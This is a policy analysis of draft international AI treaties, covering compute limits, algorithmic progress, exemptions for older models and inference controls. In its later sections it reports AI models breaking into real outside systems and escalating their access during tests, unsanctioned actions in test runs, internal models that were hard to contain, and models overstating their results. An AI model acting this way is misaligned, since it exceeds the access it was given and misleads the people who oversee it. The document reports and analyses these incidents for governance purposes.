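MIRI presumes that any unauthorised training run beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. It says parties could respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions, visa bans and, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military action. A count of operations alone would seem to be enough evidence.

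An honest mistake could therefore have serious consequences. Suppose a developer gets approval for 9.5 x 10^23 FLOP, but hardware faults force it to repeat a tenth of the work, bringing the total to 1.05 x 10^24. Depending on how the treaty counts repeated work, the developer has either just run late or started work on a superintelligence under the treaty's definition.

The draft has some protections. A state that discovers an oversized run must report and halt it, and may let it resume if the technical body approves. A state accused of a breach has five days to answer, and others may use force only after trying the alternatives or in an emergency. But the clause itself gives an accused state no way to show that the run was harmless.

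The EU's law has a softer rule. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that, exceptionally, it does not. A treaty could similarly let a state challenge the presumption by submitting the model for testing. MIRI's drafters might object that a cheat would use the dispute to gain time. That objection is much weaker if the run has to stop, and inspectors hold the weights, until the dispute is settled.

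### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

A fixed limit on training computation becomes more permissive as training methods improve. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a figure from a 2024 study, in which the computation needed falls to a third each year.

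If training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP when an agreement starts, and that amount falls by a factor of three each year, it takes 10^26 / 3^t FLOP after t years. This reaches a limit of 10^24 FLOP when 3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. A developer could then lawfully train a model with that ability, which would have needed a hundred times the limit at the start.

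Newer estimates are higher but very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score on this scale, C, depends on its training computation, F, as C = k log F + b. Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b covers everything else, mainly better methods and data.

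The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains models of different sizes built with much the same methods, so differences in score mostly reflect computation. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about a sixfold yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given score.

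The estimates differ widely between model families, though, from about fourfold using Llama 2 to twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to about ninefold.

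| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, leading models | 2.6 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 2.1 |

Other published estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft. At 60-fold a year, the limit would loosen a hundredfold in just over thirteen months.

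The rate may also change. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, shortly before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in an earlier period, which Reason reports began in March 2024. Anthropic's recent pace may therefore be about double a pace that had already roughly doubled.

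That comparison is rough, because one study covers the whole industry and the other covers a single company. The method in *A Rosetta Stone* also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. But if training efficiency did start improving 1.9 times as fast, a threefold yearly saving would become about eightfold, and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.2.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, suggests that much of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than from a stream of new ideas. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a method saves more computation in a large run than in a small one, efficiency will appear to improve every year simply because runs keep growing.

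A ban on large runs would stop that growth, and efficiency might then improve much more slowly than the historical trend suggests. Nobody has good data on this yet. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale because they had too little data to test the assumption. Negotiators would be unwise to rely on a slowdown, but the years in the table may be too pessimistic if the cap holds.

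*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Cheaper computation makes a FLOP limit less expensive to break, but it doesn't loosen the limit, because a training run still takes the same number of operations. Together with a threefold gain from better methods, it cuts the cost of reaching a given ability almost fourfold each year.

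### Ability that the count does not capture

Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they run for longer, which takes more inference but no more training. MIRI's limit therefore allows a model trained with 9 x 10^23 FLOP whether it spends a second or a week on each problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and describe reasoning models as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs.

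Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters can produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. The argument is reasonable for now, but it weakens each time somebody finds a way to get the same result with less computation, a problem that a rule on training cannot fix.

Distillation is a harder problem. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because much of a distilled model's ability may come from computation used outside its own training. The sixfold figure therefore excludes one of the cheapest ways to build a capable small model. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could keep distillation off its list of approved methods, and inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs.

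Spreading a training run over many places does not change the total computation either, but it makes the run harder to find. Ten separate clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if they lost no time to slow connections. MIRI's draft covers such runs on paper, since its definition of a monitored cluster includes chips in different places that work on the same task.

Enforcement depends on detecting training spread across unmonitored clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of these clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for telltale traffic, or having intelligence agencies do the detection. He accepts that a competent adversary might hide the traffic. The problem is likely to grow because large AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for this kind of training.

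### Lowering the limit and restricting research

States could lower the limit as training methods improve. Miotti proposes that they meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test new models in secure conditions and use the results to update the thresholds. The draft's monitoring band therefore also gives early warning that the limit is too high, which would be the case if models trained with 5 x 10^23 FLOP started doing what only much larger ones could do before.

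The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both accepted it. A deadlock would leave the old limit in place, and with steady algorithmic progress that limit would become weaker every month. Negotiators could reverse this default by including an automatic yearly cut that takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it.

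Such cuts would soon bring the limit down to what ordinary equipment can do. At a threefold yearly rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 x 10^23 after two years, 10^22 after 4.2 years and 10^20 after 8.4 years. One H100 can do 10^20 operations in 28 hours. At a sixfold rate, the limit would reach 10^20 in about five years. Barnett expects compute limits to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

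This is why MIRI would restrict research too. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI ability grows through both computation and methods, so limiting only one would not stop the growth. They also worry that a sudden advance in methods could make a limit obsolete before anyone had time to revise it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

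According to MIRI, the restricted areas would include training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and methods that greatly reduce the computation a general-purpose model needs. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would not be restricted. The technical body could prohibit a line of research outright or allow it under supervision.

Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. The drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But researchers can work out a new training idea on paper, and they need a data centre only to test it at scale. The measure would also restrict scientists who do not intend to build anything dangerous, for as long as the treaty lasted.

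Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests this problem is closer than it was when MIRI wrote its draft in 2025. A compute limit may still be the best first barrier, but the longer states wait to adopt it, the less time it gains.

### Using computation to choose which models to test

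An agreement can use a compute limit just to select the models officials should examine, and then judge each of those models by what it can do. This way, a developer knows before training whether its model will need testing, and a large but harmless model can still go on sale.

The US bill of 2025 has this structure. A system trained with more than 10^26 operations would enter the federal testing programme, whose results would guide later regulation. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress took two years to approve it and the computation needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a model that originally needed 10^26 operations would need only 2.8 x 10^24 and would escape testing.

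The 2026 bill starts with a plain ban and moves towards case-by-case review. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes describes the trigger for the bill's pause as a hard ceiling. After the pause ends, however, computation mainly determines which developers need approval.

The EU's law deals with small but capable models better than either American bill's compute trigger, because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Without such a power, a model distilled from a much larger one could have the same abilities and never be sent to a tester.

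Two-stage designs have all the weaknesses of testing, and they find a dangerous ability only after the weights exist. MIRI therefore proposes testing only models below its prohibition threshold, where it expects surprises to be less dangerous, and forbidding larger runs in advance. Some large models that would have been safe would then never be built, unless they received a special exemption.

Combining a hard limit with tests seems better than relying on either. The limit gives protection if the tests fail, and tests of models below the limit show when it has become too high. The combination works only if the body that runs the tests can also lower the limit quickly. MIRI's draft allows such quick reductions for only 30 days at a time.

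### Model B under the compute limits

At 8 x 10^23 FLOP, Model B is below the prohibition threshold in both treaties. Under Miotti's treaty, its developer would have to show that it was following safeguards. Under MIRI's treaty, the training run would need approval and could use only methods on the approved list. The European threshold and the American bill of 2026, which uses the same threshold, would not affect Model B.

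The margin is thin, however. If the developer trained in 32-bit arithmetic, MIRI's count would double to 1.6 x 10^24 and the run would be illegal. If the developer instead used 3 x 10^23 FLOP to have Model A write training examples first, the total would be 1.1 x 10^24. That would exceed a limit that counted synthetic data, as the EU's method does, but it would not exceed MIRI's limit. The run would take a little over nine days on 1,000 H100s at full speed, so the developer could finish it long before officials settled a dispute over how to count.

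The date of the run matters as much as its size. Model A took 5 x 10^25 FLOP, about 62 times as much as Model B would. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a run the size of Model B's could match Model A after about 3.8 years, and after 2.3 years if it falls sixfold. Model B would then be able to do much of the work of AI research without having exceeded the limit. MIRI's list of approved methods is supposed to prevent this by keeping newer, more efficient techniques out of monitored runs, so Model B's abilities depend largely on how well the research restrictions have worked.

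## What happens to models trained before the agreement?

A limit on new training doesn't affect Model A, which its company finished before the agreement and can keep selling. Negotiators have four main options for such a model: exempt it completely, exempt it but limit further training, exempt it until a deadline, or ban anyone from possessing it. If the agreement doesn't mention old models, the general law of treaties determines how it applies to them.

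### The default in treaty law

The general rule is Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Unless states agree otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to any act that took place, or "any situation which ceased to exist", before the treaty entered into force for that state, according to the text published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. This matters little here because, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, Article 28 wrote down an existing rule of international law.

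Suppose a treaty enters into force on 1 January, and a company finished training a model the previous October. The company's government did not breach the treaty by allowing the training, because it ended before the treaty took effect. But on 2 January the company still holds the weights and sells access to the model. Because the possession and sales are continuing, a ban on possession or use applies to them from the treaty's first day without being retroactive. If the company had deleted the weights in November, there would be no possession or use for the ban to cover.

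Article 28 therefore protects completed training runs but not the models they produced. Whether a treaty covers those models depends on which acts it forbids.

A state might also try to exempt its own models when it joins. The Vienna Convention lets a state reject part of a treaty by making a reservation, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Miotti's draft has no clause on reservations. A government with a large model in service could accept the limit on computation but reserve the right to keep that model, and other states would have to argue over whether the reservation was compatible with the treaty's purpose. A one-sentence ban on reservations would prevent this.

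### Full exemption

Exempting old models completely is the easiest option to negotiate, because nobody has to give anything up, but it is also easy to abuse. If the exemption covers the model rather than its weights as they stood on the cut-off date, a company could keep training a 2026 model for years and still call it old. It could use 10^27 FLOP on this, a thousand times the limit for a new run, and end up with a system very different from the one the negotiators exempted.

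One remedy is to end the exemption when somebody changes the model. The EU AI Act's transition rules, in Article 111, do this for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies to those on the market before a set date only if their design changes significantly after it. This closes the loophole, but companies and regulators have to agree on what counts as a significant change.

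### MIRI's cap on further training

MIRI's draft replaces that judgement with a limit of 10^23 FLOP on each post-training run. It counts any further training of an AI created before the agreement entered into force as post-training, even if the company simply resumes training it on huge amounts of text.

Running the old model stays legal indefinitely, and small changes to it need no permission. Changes that use between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP need the same approvals as a new training run. Training runs above 10^23 FLOP are illegal unless the technical body makes an exception.

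A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s at full speed. That is enough for a good deal of fine-tuning, but not for some of the largest recent gains from post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP and that training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, took about 4 x 10^24. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took several times 10^23 FLOP, more than the cap would have allowed. The cap would block less as methods improved. If the conversion took 5 x 10^23 FLOP, and the computation needed falls threefold a year, it would fit under the cap after about a year and a half.

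The main reason for leaving old models in use is that a ban on them would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The count would be higher today because developers have kept training large models. Many of the models in the 2025 count are open-weight, so their developers cannot recall them. Scher and colleagues conclude that states could not stop people from using these models but could prevent large changes to them, because large changes need many chips.

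This reasoning does not cover a model like Model A, because its weights sit on one company's servers and the company could switch it off at any time. For closed models, the case for an exemption rests on their value to users and on diplomacy. Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to services such as existing versions of ChatGPT, and they expect that being allowed to continue using AI chips under supervision will attract countries to the agreement.

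Inspection is also easier if old models may keep running. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could require slow network cables, so that a data centre could serve old models to customers but would be close to useless for training new ones. They would find it much harder to check that an old model was not doing harmful work.

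The draft's testing article lets the technical body test models that come from declared training or post-training. Read literally, the article gives the body no power to test an old model that nobody has trained since the agreement, so inspectors could end up never examining the world's largest models.

### Small updates that add up

Companies often update the models they sell to fix faults, add recent information or improve performance. MIRI's cap and the one in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* both apply to each training run, so a company can split its updates across several runs that each stay under the cap. Even over a single year, this allows much more training than a cap on the lifetime total would.

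| Updates to one old model in a year | Total added (FLOP) | Cap of 10^23 on each run | Cap of 10^23 on the model's lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1.2 x 10^23 | 1.2 x 10^23 | Illegal | Illegal |
| 12 runs of 9 x 10^22 | 1.1 x 10^24 | Legal with approval | Second run illegal |
| 55 runs of 9 x 10^21 | 5 x 10^23 | Legal without approval | Twelfth run illegal |

If the treaty caps each run separately, a company that updates its model every month would add more computation in a year than the treaty allows for a whole new model. A company that does 55 small runs would never need permission, and it could do them all on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed.

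MIRI's drafters could answer that inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and would notice a monthly series. They could also argue that the draft defines a training run broadly enough to count a planned series as a single run. Both answers help with the monthly updates but not much with the 55 small runs, which nobody has to report.

A lifetime cap deals with both, but it needs a rule for copies. The sensible method is to trace each copy's history and count only the computation that contributed to it. Otherwise, if ten users each fine-tuned their own copy of an open-weight model, the tenth could be banned because of computation the other nine did, which would be absurd. People can also merge separately trained copies by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation, so a merged model's count should be the combined total of the copies that went into it. An inspector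 could trace this history inside one company, but the record probably would not exist for an open-weight model that has passed through several anonymous users.

A strict lifetime cap would also stop companies from repairing old models. A company that had used up its 10^23 FLOP could not train the model to resist a newly discovered trick for getting weapons advice out of it. Negotiators could add a small yearly allowance, perhaps 10^22 FLOP, and let the technical body approve safety repairs beyond that. Within the allowance, monthly updates would have to average less than 10^21 FLOP each, which is still enough for modest fine-tuning.

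### A deadline for compliance

The EU AI Act gives makers of older models extra time to comply. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under Article 111 a company that had put such a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027. The duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Makers of the largest models must also carry out risk assessments and report incidents.

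In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which legislators took up in 2026. It would have amended Article 111 to move the date for high-risk systems and add a grace period for the duty to mark AI-generated content. It did not change the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

The European rule works because a company can write the missing documents and run the missing tests without changing the model. But the owner of a model trained with 5 x 10^25 FLOP cannot reduce that figure to meet a lower limit on training computation. The owner can comply only by giving up the model, so a deadline under a compute limit is a delayed ban on possession.

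Postponement still gives customers time to move their software to another model, and officials time to work out how to confirm that companies have deleted their weights. A deadline makes more sense under a capability clause, because the owner might be able to train the forbidden ability out of the model and prove it to a regulator in time. The treaty would then have to exempt that training from any limit on changing old models.

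### A ban on possession that reaches back

Miotti's treaty is the strictest of the drafts. It covers possession of any system above 10^24 FLOP and has no grace period after entry into force. The treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, so companies in the first two states could have about two months' notice before their largest models became illegal. The American bill's clause on precursor traits also covers possession, but whether it applies depends on what a model can do.

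Smaller models would also be affected. Miotti's safeguards for systems above 10^21 FLOP apply to users as well as developers, so read literally they would cover customers of existing models.

A ban on possession would treat everyone alike, need no definition of an old model, and leave no large models in service for someone to misuse. But businesses would lose software they depend on, and companies would lose assets they had built lawfully and might demand compensation. Scher and colleagues raise the issue of compensation for chips, noting that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays. Companies could well make similar claims over weights.

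A ban on possessing old models would also give companies a reason to keep copies secretly, particularly if they suspected their competitors of doing so. An exemption would encourage companies to declare their old models, because declaring them would make them legal.

### The rush before the cut-off date

If models trained before the agreement stay exempt permanently, training computation done before the cut-off date is worth more to a company than the same computation done afterwards. Companies would then have good reason to start their largest training runs as soon as a treaty looked likely.

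Companies would not need much warning to train a new model before an agreement took effect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform about 2.6 x 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, roughly five times the compute used to train Model A. A company would gain nothing from this under Miotti's treaty, which would make the new model illegal when it entered into force, but under MIRI's agreement it could run the model for as long as the agreement lasted. A rush to train new models could even defeat the agreement's purpose, since Scher and colleagues accept that their framework would not be enough if somebody had already trained a model that was dangerous to run.

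Treaty law offers a partial remedy for a rush to train larger models before an agreement takes effect. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force. A government that let its companies triple the size of their models in that period would arguably be in breach. But the duty begins only at signature, and a government could argue that one more large training run does not defeat a treaty whose main purpose is to prevent superintelligence.

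Article 25 offers a firmer option, letting states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratification. They could apply the limits on training from the day of signature and leave the inspections and chip registers until later. A state can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, so the others would at least know.

Neither remedy covers the months or years of negotiation before anyone signs. The states could cover that period by backdating the cut-off. If they announced talks on 1 March and agreed that any eventual treaty would exempt only models finished by then, a company that trained a larger model that summer would know it might have to delete the model. Article 28 would not prevent this, because the treaty would regulate the company's present possession of the model.

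Backdating works only if companies believe the announced date will hold. A state whose laboratories had finished an impressive model during the talks would push to move the date, and the others might agree to get its signature. Under MIRI's plan for building up to an agreement, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before they negotiated binding limits. This would help a little, since each could see if the other was rushing.

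A simpler option would be to exempt only models trained with less than, say, 10^26 FLOP, so that a last-minute run above that limit would be a waste of money. Companies would still have a reason to rush to train models up to the limit, and it would have to be high enough for the leading states to accept.

### A permanent lead for whoever is ahead

Exempting existing models would let some states keep models that no other state could lawfully build. A country without such a model would have to rent access from a company abroad or use smaller models.

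Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A freeze could make a lead of that size last as long as the agreement, which its drafters think might be decades. China would therefore have reason to demand a late cut-off date or the retirement of the largest old models. The United States would object, and Scher and colleagues already count the loss of its technological lead among the agreement's costs.

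Better training methods would eventually let a lawful new model match Model A, but MIRI's draft would restrict research into those methods. More effective restrictions would therefore make the leader's advantage last longer.

Sharing access to AI is the obvious compensation. Miotti's treaty commits states to sharing the benefits of safe AI with the whole world but doesn't specify how. Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join. But a supplier could cut off a country that relied on rented access, and Scher and colleagues also mention banning access to AI models as a way to put pressure on states outside the agreement.

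A treaty could instead exempt old models for a few years and then require their owners to retire any above the limit. The leader would keep its advantage while its customers adjusted, and the others would know when that advantage would end. This seems fairer than a permanent exemption. It would do nothing about old open-weight models, but every country already has access to those.

### Proving which models existed on the date

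Any exemption that depends on a date will lead to disputes about which models existed on that date. The EU avoids most of these disputes because its rule depends on when a company put the model on the market, which is a public event. A treaty that covered models in internal use would need other evidence of when they existed.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires states to register all their large chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force. A register of models could work similarly and would be much cheaper. The owner would run each weight file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and send the string to the technical body. Changing the file even slightly gives a completely different string. An inspector could later compute the string for the owner's model and check it against the register, without the owner having to hand over the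 weights.

A registered hash shows that the file existed when the company registered it, but not how much computation went into it, so the company would also have to keep its training records. The register would need to close on the cut-off date. If companies had 120 days, as they do for chips, a laboratory could finish an illegal training run in the third month and register the result as an old model while inspectors were still looking for the chips that had trained it.

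**Unfinished runs.** Suppose that on the cut-off date a company has completed 4 x 10^25 FLOP of a planned 5 x 10^25 FLOP training run. Under MIRI's definition, the partly trained model appears to count as an AI created before the agreement, so the company could add only another 10^23 FLOP. It would have to stop training almost at once, but it could keep and run the model.

**Small old models.** MIRI's rules sometimes give an owner a reason to claim that an old model is new. A new model may use up to 10^24 FLOP in total, but an old one, however small, may receive only 10^23 more in a run. The owner of an old model trained with 2 x 10^23 FLOP could not add 5 x 10^23 in one run, but could get approval to discard it and train a new one from scratch with 7 x 10^23. Negotiators could fix this by letting owners train small old models up to the total limit for new ones.

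**Late joiners.** Article 28 uses the date a treaty enters into force for each state, and Miotti's treaty takes effect for a late joiner 30 days after it ratifies. MIRI's definition refers only to the date when the agreement entered into force. If that meant a separate date for each state, a country could stay outside, train an enormous model, then join and claim the exemption. MIRI's draft would make this difficult by cutting off the country's companies from advanced chips, but a single calendar date for every country, whenever it joined, would remove the incentive to try.

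### Models C and A under the four options

Under a full exemption, the user who wants to add 2 x 10^23 FLOP of post-training to Model C may go ahead. MIRI's draft would forbid doing this in a single run, which would be twice the cap. The user could legally split the work into three runs of about 6.7 x 10^22 FLOP if the inspectors approved each one. Splitting it into 23 runs of less than 10^22 FLOP would require no approval, and 16 H100s could finish them in about five months. A lifetime cap would forbid the work however it was split.

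The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. This user's modification takes a twentieth, so the user would not count as the provider of a new model. Miotti's treaty would make every copy of the model illegal in the countries that had joined, including the user's, whether or not the user trained it any further. This is the clearest rule for Model C but also the hardest to enforce.

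Model A's company has more to lose and is much easier to find. A full exemption would let it keep selling the model and train it without limit. A deadline like the EU's would let it keep selling access for two years, but under a compute limit it would then have to give up the weights. Under Miotti's treaty, it would have to give them up as soon as the treaty took effect.

MIRI's draft would let the company keep Model A in service indefinitely and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP in any one run, which is 0.2% of the compute used in its original training. The cap would do a good job of keeping Model A roughly as capable as it was on the cut-off date. But by that date Model A could already do much of the work of AI research, and the cap does not limit how many copies the company runs or for how long.

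## When would a ban on new training not be enough?

Letting people keep old models in service is safe only if none of those models is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, write that if somebody had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Governments would also need these controls if an existing AI could do a substantial part of AI development, because it could find more efficient training methods that make up for the limits on hardware. The draft concentrates on preventing training and has no controls on inference. Scher and colleagues expect that such controls would be more invasive.

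In August 2025, Scher (2025) told an audience in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that a treaty could ban large training runs and still allow inference, because nobody had yet trained a dangerous model "to my knowledge". If someone had, Scher added, states would have to draw the line elsewhere. Developers have since trained many stronger models, some of which are not public.

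### How an old model can do more without new training

Model A's weights would stay almost the same under MIRI's draft, but its owner could keep getting more ability out of them, for example by building better software around the model. A model that only answers questions cannot break into a computer by itself, but it might be able to if somebody connects it to a program that runs its code, stores its notes and passes parts of the job to other copies. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) expects short tests to miss some problems in more capable models, such as those that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. Better software, like better prompting, could therefore bring out a dangerous ability after a model had passed inspection.

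The owner can also use more computation on each task. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a network in 1% of its attempts, and the user can tell immediately whether an attempt worked. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, or 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. Cheaper chips and faster software would let more people afford 500 attempts.

Of the model's possible uses, AI research undermines a compute limit the most. If Model A's help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a legal training run the size of Model B's could match Model A after about 1.9 years, instead of 3.8 years at the usual threefold rate. MIRI's research restrictions would forbid much of this work, but they rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and a company that gives the work to software has fewer people who could report it.

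### Could an existing model cause a catastrophe?

The clearest public evidence concerns hacking. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's share prospectus, in one case a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings.

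Developers other than Anthropic also have this problem. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Britain's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them.

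None of these accounts describes harm near the scale that worries MIRI. The Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises, so those incidents are weak evidence of how often a model would attack something unprompted. They do show that existing models can break into real systems without further training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a more capable swarm of agents could have built a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that controlled much of the internet. But he was describing a stronger system than the one in the incident, and a training ban might prevent such a system if nobody has built it yet.

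It is hard for outsiders to know whether anyone has already trained a dangerous model. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

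Employees' fears are weaker evidence than a published test, and fear of release is partly fear of misuse by customers, which internal use avoids. Still, the report matters a great deal for an exemption based on a date, because MIRI's draft, if states signed it now, would let both companies keep running these models indefinitely and give the international technical body no clear power to test them. No public evidence shows that one of these models could cause a catastrophe, but nobody outside a small circle can rule it out, which is a poor basis for a permanent exemption.

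### How much AI research can existing models do?

The other part of MIRI's condition is easier to examine, because Anthropic has begun to measure it. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

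Anthropic estimated that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. No area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this kind of research, though an agent is not equal to a researcher.

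The 26% is a rough figure. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method in the industry. The figure is also a share of tasks, which could be mostly routine engineering, so it doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is better evidence that AI is helping.

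Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so we can infer little from their scores about whether they could have invented it.

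These findings are compatible because a laboratory full of skilled people can work much faster when software takes over the coding and the experiments, even if the software has few good ideas of its own. If the agreement lets researchers carry on as before, METR's estimate is the better guide, and the strongest internal models already fail MIRI's condition. If the agreement forbids the research, the remaining danger is a small secret team that relies on the AI for ideas as well as labour. Epoch's test suggests that such a team would not have got very far with the models available in mid-2026, but this is only partly reassuring because developers already have stronger ones.

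Scher and colleagues expected their agreement to be enough if states adopted it soon. More than a year later, I would not assume the exemption for old models is safe, and negotiators would have to choose some control on how people use them.

### Limiting how much a model runs

The mildest control leaves a model in service but limits the hardware that runs it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes limits on inference as well as training.

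For example, suppose Model A has a trillion weights. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 x 10^12 FLOP, so an H100 at full speed could generate about 500 tokens a second. Chips running models spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume a tenth of that speed, or 50 tokens a second. An agent writing continuously at that speed would need the equivalent of one H100. A company that wanted 30,000 agents would need about 30,000 H100s, and a limit of 1,000 H100s on Model A would hold it to about 1,000 agents.

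Limiting the chips available to run models would constrain automated research, which needs many agents for a long time. It would do much less to stop a user who wants one dangerous answer, such as a weapon design, since a single copy can provide it. The limit would also loosen as software improves, just as a training limit does. If engineers doubled the number of tokens per chip, the same chips would support twice as many agents.

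An inference limit would barely affect Model C, whose weights are public. MIRI's draft would not require monitoring of clusters of up to 16 H100s, and on the same assumptions each could run about 16 agents of a model that size. Somebody with many such clusters could run hundreds. Slow network connections stop scattered clusters from training together, but they would not stop them from running agents, because copies of a model can work separately.

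Inspectors would also have to learn something about what each data centre is doing. In one method Scher describes, the owner hands over enough information about a sample of jobs for someone else to repeat part of the computation and compare the results. For inference, that information would include customers' questions and documents, which is probably a large part of what MIRI means by "more invasive".

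### Keeping a model out of AI research

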